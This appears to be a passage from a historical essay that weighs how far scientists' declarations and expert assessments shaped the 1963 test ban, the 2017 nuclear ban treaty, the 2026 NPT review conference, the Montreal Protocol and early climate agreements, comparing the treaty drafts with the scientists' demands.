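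The experts recommended a worldwide network of about 180 control posts, some of them on ships. They estimated that the network could identify about 90% of earthquakes on land as natural if the signals were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton explosion, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. If the signals were only as strong as those from a 1-kiloton explosion, it could identify only a small share. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of events that the posts could not identify.

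The experts based their seismic estimates on data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier on 19 September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, well below the 5-kiloton threshold, so they had to extrapolate upwards. They still agreed that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible.

They finished on 21 August, and the next day Eisenhower offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also refrained and joined talks on putting the detection plan into effect. Britain made the same offer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban Talks* (1958), both would extend the suspension year by year if there was progress towards disarmament. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September, but negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October as planned. After two more Soviet tests in the first days of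 November, none of the three powers tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the experts' report than for the manifesto or the petition. The report came out before Eisenhower offered talks, and his offer included its detection plan. He had also said beforehand that there would be no political talks until the scientists agreed, so a deadlock among them would probably have delayed or prevented the negotiations. The Soviet Union had announced in March that it would stop testing if others did, and the public was worried about fallout, which helps to explain why Eisenhower wanted talks. The report helps to explain why he could announce them in August over the Pentagon's objections, and why they were about control posts.

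Each side then used the report for its own purposes. American and British officials treated it as a plan to carry out before any permanent ban. Soviet diplomats argued that governments could ban tests at once and settle the controls later, since experts had found monitoring feasible.

### How the agreed figures came apart

In October 1958, shortly before the suspension began, the United States completed a series of 37 tests, seven of them underground. Five of the underground tests produced seismic waves strong enough to check the experts' estimates. In January 1959 American diplomats told the Geneva conference that small underground tests were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data, but in November they agreed to send their scientists to a new round of talks, called Technical Working Group 2.

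The two delegations fitted different formulas to the new tests. Each formula uses base-10 logarithms to give an explosion's seismic magnitude, M, from its yield in kilotons, Y.

| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Magnitude of a 5-kiloton test | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| Magnitude of a 45-kiloton test | 5.30 | 5.30 |
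| Earthquakes a year above the magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 25,000 | 3,000 |

The formulas agree on large explosions but not on small ones, where cheating was most likely. Small earthquakes are much more common than big ones, so a difference of half a unit of magnitude greatly changes the number of earthquakes that a monitoring system must distinguish from a 1-kiloton bomb. The experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000 such earthquakes a year. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviets estimated 7,400 at first and 3,000 in their final report.

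Much of the gap came from disagreement over which measurements to trust. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered the signals unreliable. The American seismologist Carl Romney insisted on using all the data. The statistician John Tukey said that other statisticians would look at anyone who followed the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way". The Soviets objected that the American seismographs did not match the instruments specified in 1958. Fisk answered that no existing seismograph did, including the Soviet ones.

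The Americans also had a new theory from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. Its scientists calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity might make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. If so, an explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could escape detection. One Soviet expert replied that a cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and another said it might even make the signal stronger.

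Barth found that the scientists' positions in these disputes always matched their nationalities. The American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban, but they agreed on the technical questions. Hans Bethe, who wanted a ban, and Albert Latter of RAND, who did not want one, both defended the cavity theory. This suggests that the Americans weren't simply arguing for the policies they preferred. Barth also found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the U.S. government had told its delegation to stress disagreement.

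Governments had nonetheless set the terms. Senior American policymakers told their scientists to update the detection estimates using the new data. The Soviet delegation's agenda excluded reopening those estimates, and its chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 Geneva report like a binding contract. The scientists at Geneva had agreed on a text without sharing the standards of evidence that Haas expects of an expert network, and their disagreement emerged as soon as they had data from more than one explosion.

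A negotiated technical report can commit governments to start negotiating, but they will back it only while both sides accept its figures. Fedorov's side stood by the report because it supported an immediate ban. The Americans felt free to revise it because their data had changed. The group broke up in dispute and handed the problem back to the diplomats.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

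The diplomats negotiated for three more years. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered no more than three. The three powers then set aside the question of underground tests, and in July 1963 they initialled a treaty in Moscow that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government could detect most of these tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed neither control posts nor inspectors. Jacobson and Stein (1966) point out in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that it was the first major arms control treaty between the Cold War rivals.

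Paradowski credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 more than any other event with making Kennedy and Khrushchev ready to compromise. The United States and Britain had already proposed two draft treaties that August, one covering all tests and one excluding underground tests. The crisis may have made the leaders more willing to accept the limited version.

We can't tell from the text of the 1963 treaty whether the campaigners or the technical dispute shaped it, because either could have produced the same terms. Tests above ground caused most of the fallout that voters feared, and governments could detect those tests without inspectors. The negotiating history suggests that the treaty exempted underground tests because they were harder to detect without inspections, which the two sides could not agree on. Public opinion more likely explains why the leaders wanted a partial treaty once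 a full one was out of reach, and why they did not go further. After 1963 most people lost interest in testing, because their anger had been about fallout.

Kennedy also had to promise the military a vigorous underground programme to get the treaty through the Senate. The two superpowers carried out nearly 500 tests between 1945 and 1963, and more than 700 underground tests from then until 1981. Pauling's petition had asked for an end to all tests, but its signatories got a large cut in fallout and no slowdown in weapons development. The argument over detection led the United States to spend far more on seismology, and lasted until governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban in the 1990s.

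### The letter to the ban talks of 2017

A later group of scientists wrote to governments that already agreed with them. UN talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons opened in New York on 27 March 2017. That day, organisers gave the conference's president a letter from more than 3,000 scientists in over 80 countries, including 28 Nobel laureates, as Conn (2017) reported in *Hawking, Higgs and Over 3,000 Other Scientists Support UN Nuclear Ban Negotiations*. In the Future of Life Institute's *UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons Open Letter*, the signatories warned that smoke from nuclear fires could cause a global collapse of food supplies. They supported the talks and urged their own governments to do the same, but proposed no wording for the treaty.

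In July, 122 countries voted for the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, one voted against and one abstained. The treaty bans its members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In the preamble, governments mention "human survival" and "food security" and acknowledge the efforts of many groups, including academics.

The letter is unlikely to have caused this apparent uptake, because the General Assembly had already decided in 2016 to hold the negotiations. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the initiative grew out of concern about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which governments had examined at conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. Food shortages after a nuclear war were already part of the campaigners' case. In an appeal published by the Peace and Health Blog in October 2016, Nobel laureates warned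 that 100 nuclear explosions over cities could put two billion people at risk of starvation. They asked governments to vote for the resolution that authorised the talks. The appeal came before the decision it was meant to affect, but after the resolution's supporters had submitted it.

Scientists may have contributed more through the earlier conferences, where they presented evidence before governments chose their policies. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part in the 2017 negotiations, and the resulting treaty binds only states that join.

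### The laureates' declaration and the 2026 review conference

In July 2025, Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met in Chicago and issued a declaration aimed mainly at the states with nuclear weapons. The University of Chicago counted 13 laureates and 40 experts behind it when it was issued. By that autumn, 129 laureates and 44 experts had signed, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025).

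*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published in full by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes much more specific demands than the 1955 manifesto. The signatories asked Russia and the United States to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting their long-range nuclear weapons, and to start negotiating a successor. They asked all nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of nuclear command as militaries adopt AI, and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear force. They also called for less investment in missile defence and for a test-ban treaty to enter into force. New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

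That spring, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) met in New York for the review conference they hold every five years. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those with them promise to pursue disarmament. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote a series of drafts, so readers can trace several of the laureates' demands from one version to the next. The table draws on the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) and Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026), a comparison of the drafts written on the eve of the final session.

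| What the laureates asked for in July 2025 | Earlier drafts, spring 2026 | Final draft, 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the moratorium on nuclear tests and bring the test-ban treaty into force | Included | Kept |
| Negotiate a successor to New START and respect its limits meanwhile | Included | Deleted |
| Keep nuclear weapons under human control | Included | Deleted |
| Expand crisis communications | Included in less detail | Included in more detail |

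Governments adopted no final text at the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the third in a row to end without one. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that Viet, the conference president, never put the final draft to a decision because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons and Iran refused to accept it.

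What happened to each demand depended on which governments cared about it. The United States tried to remove language supporting the test-ban treaty, but most of the conference resisted. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries, backed the passage on human control, as did Switzerland, Mexico and South Korea. According to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), Viet still dropped it after Russia called it unnecessary. The test-ban language had an advantage because NPT members had endorsed such a treaty for decades, while the demand for human control was newer.

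The laureates' declaration came out nine months before the conference, early enough to have influenced it, but its demands are too common for the timing to be strong evidence that it did. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Mexico pressed for human control in a UN resolution in autumn 2025. A historian would need evidence that Mexican or Swiss diplomats had used the laureates' text before crediting them. The demand for two people in every launch decision is rarer, so finding it in the drafts would be better evidence, but neither account of the drafts mentions it.

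Pugwash published twelve analyses on 27 April, as the conference opened, and announced them in *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026). By then governments had been preparing their positions for years. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that another assembly of laureates met at the Pope's summer residence in July, two months after the conference failed, and issued a Rome Declaration. They called for the elimination of nuclear weapons and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. The next NPT review conference is in 2031.

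## Did scientific consensus produce the ozone treaty?

New data led governments to strengthen the ozone treaty soon after they signed it, whereas in the nuclear test talks new data had broken up an agreement that scientists had reached only months earlier. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and in London in June 1990 the members agreed to stop using them. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) says scientific assessments were the basis for the negotiations. WMO coordinated those assessments, so it has an interest in the claim, but we can check much of it against the surviving drafts.

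### The chemistry

A layer of ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, lies some 15 to 35 kilometres up in the stratosphere and absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents, are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine breaks down ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which does even more damage. In 1974, two scientists in the United States published the hypothesis that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, acknowledged in a 1986 position statement that losing ozone could mean more skin cancer and damage to crops.

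CFCs also last a long time in the air, about 130 years for the common refrigerant CFC-12, so their concentration keeps rising even if emissions stop growing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told delegates in February 1987 that use would have to fall by 85% at once just to hold the concentration steady, according to a New York Times article in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone V* (2024), a file of White House papers.

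### Two years of talks

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. They also authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to start talks on a protocol that might require cuts. Two months later British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts. The discovery of this "ozone hole" therefore can't explain why governments decided to negotiate, though it may have affected what they agreed.

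In early 1986 WMO and UNEP published an international assessment by about 150 scientists. It gave delegations a shared account of the chemistry, but nobody could yet explain the Antarctic losses. UNEP warned negotiators in a 1986 background paper that the implications of these losses for the rest of the world were unknown.

The talks opened in Geneva that December. In a discussion paper, *Protection of the Ozone Layer*, the European Community (1986) suggested limiting production of two chemicals, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and only considering limits on others. The Americans wanted to cover all the long-lived CFCs and the halons, and eventually to eliminate most uses. When delegates met again in Vienna in February 1987, the Austrian chairman, Winfried Lang, envisaged a freeze followed by a 20% cut. Benedick called 20% "totally unacceptable". West Germany was ready to seek 50%, while Britain was furthest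 from the American position.

The delegates also disagreed about which chemicals to control. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the February session, they all accepted controls on CFC-11 and CFC-12 but agreed on no others. Yet the scientists on the delegations had already ranked CFC-113, a solvent, and the halons as the next greatest threats.

### The Würzburg meeting

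At that session the United States circulated an analysis of how different cuts would affect the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had produced it with a single simplified model, and the other delegations had no way to check it. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran UNEP, feared that governments would use disagreement among scientists as an excuse to do nothing. UNEP called a meeting of modellers in Würzburg, West Germany, for 9 and 10 April, less than three weeks before the next session.

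The meeting's report, UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), shows how closely UNEP tied the science to the draft treaty. Lang had drafted an article on control measures with blanks or ranges for the dates and percentages. UNEP and Lang chose options to fill these in, and the EPA turned the options into nine scenarios of future emissions. Seven experts attended, four from the United States and one each from Belgium, Britain and Norway. They ran the scenarios on a quick, simplified model and compared its results with those of four fuller models for four of the scenarios.

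The five models produced broadly similar results. They predicted a global ozone loss of 6.1% to 10.2% by 2050 under a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 that developed countries mostly obeyed. The ozone layer thinned under every option tested, including a 50% cut in long-lived CFCs and halons. A truly worldwide freeze on all the main chemicals would keep the loss below 2%.

The experts also concluded that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would not be enough. In the scenario with only those controls, yearly emissions of CFC-113 rose from 132 million kilograms in 1985 to 828 million in 2050. Freezing CFC-113 as well, with the same compliance, halved the 2050 figure to 413 million.

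The modellers were cautious about the agreement among their models, because the models treated the chemistry in similar ways and could all have shared the same error. Nobody had adequately validated any of them against the real atmosphere. The largest uncertainty was the choice of scenario, especially how fast developing countries would increase their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The experts also asked for simpler scenarios, and UNEP circulated the results on 24 April.

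Three days later, Tolba told the negotiators that nobody could still oppose controls on the grounds that scientists disagreed. This went further than the modellers had. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April session records that Japan complained it had not been invited to Würzburg, and that representatives of Europe's CFC industry challenged the growth rates in the scenarios. It does not record anyone offering a rival model.

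### What changed in the draft

The table below follows the list of chemicals through 1987.

| Chemical | Delegates in February | Würzburg, 9–10 April | Draft at the end of April | Montreal, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | All agreed to control them | Not enough on their own | Included | Freeze, then 50% cut |
| CFC-113 | Disputed | Its growth would add significantly to the damage | Included | Freeze, then 50% cut |
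| CFC-114 and CFC-115 | Disputed | Little used, but similar to CFC-11 in damage per kilogram or somewhat less harmful | In brackets | Freeze, then 50% cut |
| Halons 1211 and 1301 | Disputed | Especially destructive per kilogram | Left for later | Freeze only |

CFC-113 moved from disputed to agreed within three weeks of the Würzburg meeting, which fits the idea that the meeting widened the list. But the Americans had been pressing for a broad list all along, and the scientists on the delegations had ranked CFC-113 as a threat in February. The meeting probably contributed by showing that the conclusion didn't depend on one American model. Even then, the European Community warned that its proposals applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12. The list was still open in July, when UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), the draft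 for Montreal, had alternative wording in its title.

The best evidence of scientific influence is that the treaty uses seven values set by scientists, which governments would not have reached by bargaining. At the April session, a scientific working group gave each chemical an "ozone depleting potential", the damage done by a kilogram of it compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The values were 1 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113, 0.6 for CFC-115, 3 for halon-1211 and 10 for halon-1301. The annex of the *Montreal Protocol* (EUR-Lex's copy) has the same values, although the group had called four of them provisional. Governments multiply each chemical's tonnage by its value and add up the results, and the limits apply to the total, so a country can choose which CFCs to cut first.

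The values also show why the list mattered. In 1985 the world produced about 160 million kilograms of CFC-113, equivalent to 128 million kilograms of CFC-11. It produced only about 20 million kilograms of the two halons, but these were equivalent to 130 million kilograms of CFC-11 (10 million × 10 plus 10 million × 3). Together the three chemicals accounted for nearly a quarter of the damage in the group's table, and a treaty limited to CFC-11 and CFC-12 would not have covered them.

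The scientists had much less influence on the size of the cut. Lang had proposed a 20% cut in February, before Würzburg, and the April draft included 20% with a further 30% in brackets. These add up to the 50% cut that governments adopted, which West Germany had been ready to seek since February. No modeling result indicated that a 50% cut would be safe. Governments settled on it because it lay between what the Europeans had offered and what the Americans wanted. According to the Clinton White House, the final treaty required members to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998, while developing countries that used few CFCs had ten more years to comply.

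### The Ozone Trends Panel

Until 1988 the case for cuts rested mainly on predictions. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, re-examined decades of measurements to see whether ozone had already declined. In March 1988 it announced losses of 1.7% to 3% over much of the Northern Hemisphere and concluded that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. These losses were about as large as the global loss of 1.7% to 3.3% that the Würzburg models had predicted for 1985 to 2020 under a weak freeze, although the two figures cover different areas and periods.

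The panel cannot have caused American ratification, because the Senate had unanimously approved the treaty on 14 March (Reagan, 1988, *Statement on Signing the Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Substances*), shortly before the panel reported. The panel probably did change DuPont's position. In February three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman refused. Three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

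Little else important changed in those three weeks, apart from the Senate vote, which the company could have foreseen. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, a DuPont executive, linked the decision to advances in the science and put the phase-out at the turn of the century. A company has reasons to prefer this explanation to one about lawsuits or profits from substitutes, but DuPont had those motives in early March too, when it refused. In October 1991, it similarly moved its phase-out forward by three to five years after UNEP and WMO found that ozone was declining faster than expected (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991)).

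With DuPont's decision, the largest producer dropped its objection to a phase-out. In September 1988, EPA head Lee Thomas cited the panel when he first called on governments to go beyond the Montreal Protocol, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. In Helsinki in May 1989, governments declared that they intended to end CFC use by 2000.

In London in 1990, the parties wrote that date into the treaty and agreed to phase out halons as well, except for essential uses. They also added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that the Montreal text didn't cover.

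The Trends Panel reported before governments chose to end CFC use, and officials cited its findings as their reason. The findings were not the only reason, because American legislators had already called for a stronger treaty in November 1987, before the panel reported. The expert panels that governments set up under the treaty had less influence on that choice, because governments only approved them at the Helsinki meeting, too late for their reports to influence the declaration there. They had more chance to influence the list of controlled chemicals. In UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), prepared that November, experts modelled what would happen if governments ended CFC use but left methyl chloroform uncontrolled, and in London governments agreed to end methyl chloroform use by 2005.

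### Four accounts of the treaty

In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Peter Haas applies his theory of expert networks to this case. He credits atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials in the EPA, the State Department and UNEP, and argues that they had the most effect where members of the network held government posts. Some evidence fits this account, since Robert Watson of NASA helped to organise the 1986 assessment, attended Würzburg and led the Trends Panel. But Britain also had capable atmospheric scientists, including one at Würzburg, and in February 1987 its government was still the furthest from the American position, so scientific expertise alone does not explain which governments wanted cuts.

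Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) argues that the science was essential but that diplomacy turned it into a treaty. It stresses American pressure, Tolba's personal role and a design that let governments tighten the rules later. The April record supports this account, because the agreements on CFC-113 and the 20% cut came out of Tolba's private talks with heads of delegations. The European Community said Lang's draft had greatly helped it rethink its position, and did not credit Würzburg. However, Benedick led one of the delegations in those talks, and participants tend to remember their own work as decisive.

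The political scientist Karen Litfin disputes the idea that agreed facts pushed governments toward the treaty. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she argues that the officials and scientists who translated the research for policymakers chose how to frame it. For example, they could present the problem as a predicted loss of ozone, which depended on disputed models, or as a build-up of chlorine, which was simpler to calculate. Benedick's 85% is the second kind of number, since it concerns only how much CFC stays in the air. Litfin also thinks the Antarctic hole made caution more persuasive even though nobody could explain it. Benedick says negotiators set the hole aside for lack of an explanation, but according to the records, Argentina's delegate pointed out in February 1987 that the depletion reached almost to his country's southern border. In April the West German delegate argued that proof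 of harm to health would probably come too late to act on, which is close to the reasoning Litfin describes.

Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer: Science and Strategy* (2003) gives more weight to official assessments than to individual discoveries. An authoritative assessment narrows what governments can plausibly claim, and Tolba used Würzburg this way. Parson also argues that the treaty changed what industry could do. Once firms knew limits were coming, they looked harder for alternatives. Industry experts reported which ones worked, so governments could safely agree to deeper cuts.

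These accounts partly overlap, and each explains some stages better than others. For Montreal, the drafts suggest that assessments settled much of the list of chemicals and all of their weights, while bargaining settled the percentage cut. For London, the effects of the measurements and of industry's new options are hard to separate because DuPont responded to both. Haas's network helps explain who produced the assessments and brought them to officials' attention, but it explains less about why the reluctant governments gave way.

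*Expert Advice in Global Environmental Decision Making* (Jung 1999) compares the ozone and climate treaties and concludes that governments give advisers real authority only after broadly agreeing on the need to act. This is a reason not to give the scientists too much credit. The ozone case fits Jung's conclusion, since UNEP commissioned the Würzburg meeting while governments were still divided, and governments made expert reviews a formal part of the system only in the treaty itself.

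### Other reasons for the agreement

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, which made the limits easier to negotiate and enforce. Developed countries used more than three-quarters of them, so a treaty could achieve a lot before poorer countries had to cut anything.

The United States had also banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans in 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). By 1987 the EPA was preparing further rules. American producers that expected limits at home had good reason to want the same limits on their European competitors. This can explain why the United States pressed for a treaty, even if its government was no more persuaded by the science than others were.

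Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals help explain the 1990 London amendments better than the 1987 Montreal Protocol, although they are often given as the reason ozone was easy. In questions prepared for a White House meeting in March 1987, the Commerce Department complained that the EPA's whole plan seemed to depend on a "mysterious substance" called 134a, a refrigerant that nobody yet made in commercial quantities. Officials who read this could not have treated cheap substitutes as certain.

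The costs looked small beside the benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported an industry group's estimate that the treaty would cost the United States at least $1 billion by the end of the century. An opinion article in the Church Times cites an EPA prediction of 800,000 additional American deaths from skin cancer over 88 years if nothing was done. If the treaty prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a cost of $1 billion would come to $12,500 per life, and a cost ten times higher would come to $125,000. The cost estimate leaves out costs after 2000, and many of the deaths were decades away, but the margin is large.

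The EPA needed scientists' predictions of ozone loss to estimate deaths, so the favourable balance of costs and benefits was partly the scientists' work and can't be counted as a wholly separate cause of the treaty.

### The one open declaration

Almost all the scientific influence described here came through commissioned assessments or scientists on delegations. The Antarctic discovery was published as a journal article that contained no requests to governments. Campaigners produced the nearest thing to an open declaration. At the February 1987 session, a representative of the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, presented a statement that more than 100 non-governmental organisations in over 26 countries had joined. They asked for a 30% cut in CFC emissions within 18 months, 85% within five years and an almost complete phase-out within ten.

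Two of these numbers also appeared in the negotiations, but that probably wasn't uptake. The April draft included a 30% cut, but as a second step after a 20% cut. This second step was due within either six or eight years of the treaty taking effect, and it brought the total to the 50% that several governments already favoured. The 85% figure matches the one Benedick gave delegates in the same week. Both 85% figures most likely came from calculations of how far emissions had to fall to stop CFCs accumulating. Governments adopted neither demand at Montreal.

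The groups' ten-year deadline would have ended CFC use by about 1997. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, the European Community was asking in June 1990 for a phase-out by 1997, or at least before 2000. That was closer to the groups' position than anything governments had offered in 1987, but by 1990 governments had the Trends Panel's results and DuPont's promise. In London they chose 2000, the date Tolba had proposed in April 1987.

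Public pressure had a clearer effect on companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that makers of foam food packaging agreed in April 1988 to stop using the most harmful CFCs by the end of the year, after McDonald's and other chains warned that they would otherwise stop buying the packaging. DuPont had by then promised to stop making the chemicals but had given no date.

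## Which scientific statements left a mark on climate agreements?

The ozone negotiators received only one open declaration, so that case allows little comparison between open declarations and commissioned assessments. Climate conferences allow more, because at several of them governments already had an IPCC assessment when scientists issued a declaration, and we can compare both with the adopted text. The table covers four declarations.

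| Declaration | Signatories | Main demands | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Action, 30 September 1997, two months before Kyoto | More than 1,500 scientists | A "strong treaty" with concrete limits on emissions | Limits for industrialised countries, averaging 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 |
| Bali declaration, 6 December 2007, in the conference's first week | 212 climate scientists | At most 2°C of warming; emissions peaking within 10 to 15 years and at least halved by 2050 | "Deep cuts", with no figures |
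| Earth Statement, April 2015, seven months before Paris | 17 scientists | Warming below 2°C; a limit on total future emissions; a zero-carbon society by about 2050 | Warming "well below" 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C; emissions balanced by removals after 2050; no limit on total emissions |
| Glasgow letter, 11 November 2021, a day before the conference was due to end | More than 200 climate scientists | Immediate, large-scale action to meet the Paris limits | Recognition that 1.5°C requires a 45% cut in carbon dioxide by 2030; a "phasedown" of coal power |

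Some of these outcomes resemble the demands, but governments had other sources for nearly everything they adopted.

### From the first assessment to Kyoto

In 1989 UNEP's governing council recommended that talks on a climate treaty open as soon as possible after the IPCC's first report. The panel completed the report in August 1990, and the UN General Assembly launched negotiations that December. As with the 1958 report on nuclear tests, governments had made the start of talks depend on the experts' report, so it clearly affected the timing.

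The IPCC's findings had limited effect on the terms of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its scientists calculated that keeping atmospheric carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require an immediate cut of more than 60% in emissions from human activities. Governments made stabilising concentrations the treaty's objective, probably because of the scientists, but did not choose a level. Industrialised countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. Scientists and officials at a 1988 conference in Toronto had asked for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but the treaty did not include that target either.

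The IPCC's second assessment, completed in December 1995, included the now-famous statement that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Governments had already agreed in Berlin that April to negotiate numerical limits for industrialised countries, so the assessment cannot explain that decision. It may help explain why the United States accepted that the limits should be binding. The American delegation announced this change in Geneva in July 1996, and its head cited the IPCC's findings. The Kyoto Protocol's average cut of 5% came from bargaining over each country's target, not from an IPCC scenario.

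The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, later organised the open declaration. Its *World Scientists' Call for Action* (1997) lists signatories from 63 countries, including 110 Nobel laureates. Helm's *1,500 Scientists Urge Cuts In Emissions To Curb Warming* gives the number of laureates as 98 when the declaration was released, and the Irish Times' *Climate change threat `very real'* gives it as 98 of the 171 laureates in science.

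Its organisers mainly wanted to influence President Clinton. They released it a week before White House climate talks on 6 October and, according to a programme on ScienceBlog, hoped to present it to Vice President Gore. Henry Kendall, the physicist who chaired the group, gave it to the Secretary of the Interior instead. Kendall already had better access than a petition could provide, since he and six other scientists had briefed Clinton and Gore in person on 24 July, according to Stanford News Service (1997). The day after that briefing, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that set no limits for developing countries.

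Three weeks after the scientists' call, Clinton offered only to return American emissions to their 1990 level. In November The Irish Times' *US turns deaf ear to climate change concerns* contrasted the scientists' appeal with American policy. At Kyoto the Americans accepted a 7% cut. But Clinton never submitted the treaty to the Senate, which was certain to reject it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Climate deal gives room to all at the table* recalled ten years later. The scientists got the treaty with concrete limits that they had asked for, but two years earlier governments had already committed to negotiating one.

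The influence of declarations is also hard to separate from that of IPCC assessments, because scientists borrow from the assessments when they write declarations. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, quoted the IPCC's "discernible human influence" sentence in its statement before Kyoto (SGR (1997)). Part of a treaty can be credited to a declaration only if it reflects something that was in the declaration but not in the assessment.

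### Whose numbers were in the Bali drafts?

Enough drafts survive from the December 2007 Bali conference to make that test. Governments met there to plan what would follow the Kyoto targets, which ran until 2012. They negotiated in two tracks, one for all members of the UNFCCC and one for members of the Kyoto Protocol only. The United States had not joined the Protocol, so it had no vote in the second track.

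On 6 December 2007, a few weeks after the IPCC finished its fourth assessment, climate scientists issued a declaration organised from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Bali, climate scientists urge tough emissions limits* (2007) reported 212 signatories and quoted a spokesman who said that halving emissions would give an "even-money chance" of avoiding catastrophic climate change. According to UNSW's *Bali declaration urges tough greenhouse gas limits* (2007), five people represented the signatories at the Bali conference, and the organisers published the text in ten languages besides English.

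In UNSW's *2007 Bali Climate Declaration by Scientists* (2007), the signatories asked negotiators to treat four targets as a minimum. The table compares them with the governments' texts. Concentrations are in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that combines the warming effects of different gases.

| | Kyoto track, August | Scientists, 6 December | Drafts of 8 and 13 December | Bali Action Plan, 15 December | Kyoto track, 15 December |
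|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on warming | None | 2°C | None by 13 December | None | None |
| Peak in global emissions | Within 10–15 years | Within 10–15 years | Within 10–15 years | No figure | Within 10–15 years |
| Global emissions by 2050 | Well below half of 2000 levels | At least 50% below 1990 levels | Well below half of 2000 levels | "Deep cuts" | Well below half of 2000 levels |
| Industrialised countries' emissions by 2020 | 25–40% below 1990 levels | No figure | 25–40% below 1990 levels | No figure | 25–40% below 1990 levels |
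| Concentration of greenhouse gases | Lowest levels the IPCC assessed | Well below 450 ppm | Lowest levels the IPCC assessed (13 December) | No figure | Lowest levels the IPCC assessed |

On 8 December, two days after the declaration, the two officials leading the main talks circulated a first draft. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2007* (2007) records that the draft included an emissions peak within 10 to 15 years and a cut of more than half by 2050. A reader who saw only the declaration and this draft might conclude that the scientists had supplied the figures.

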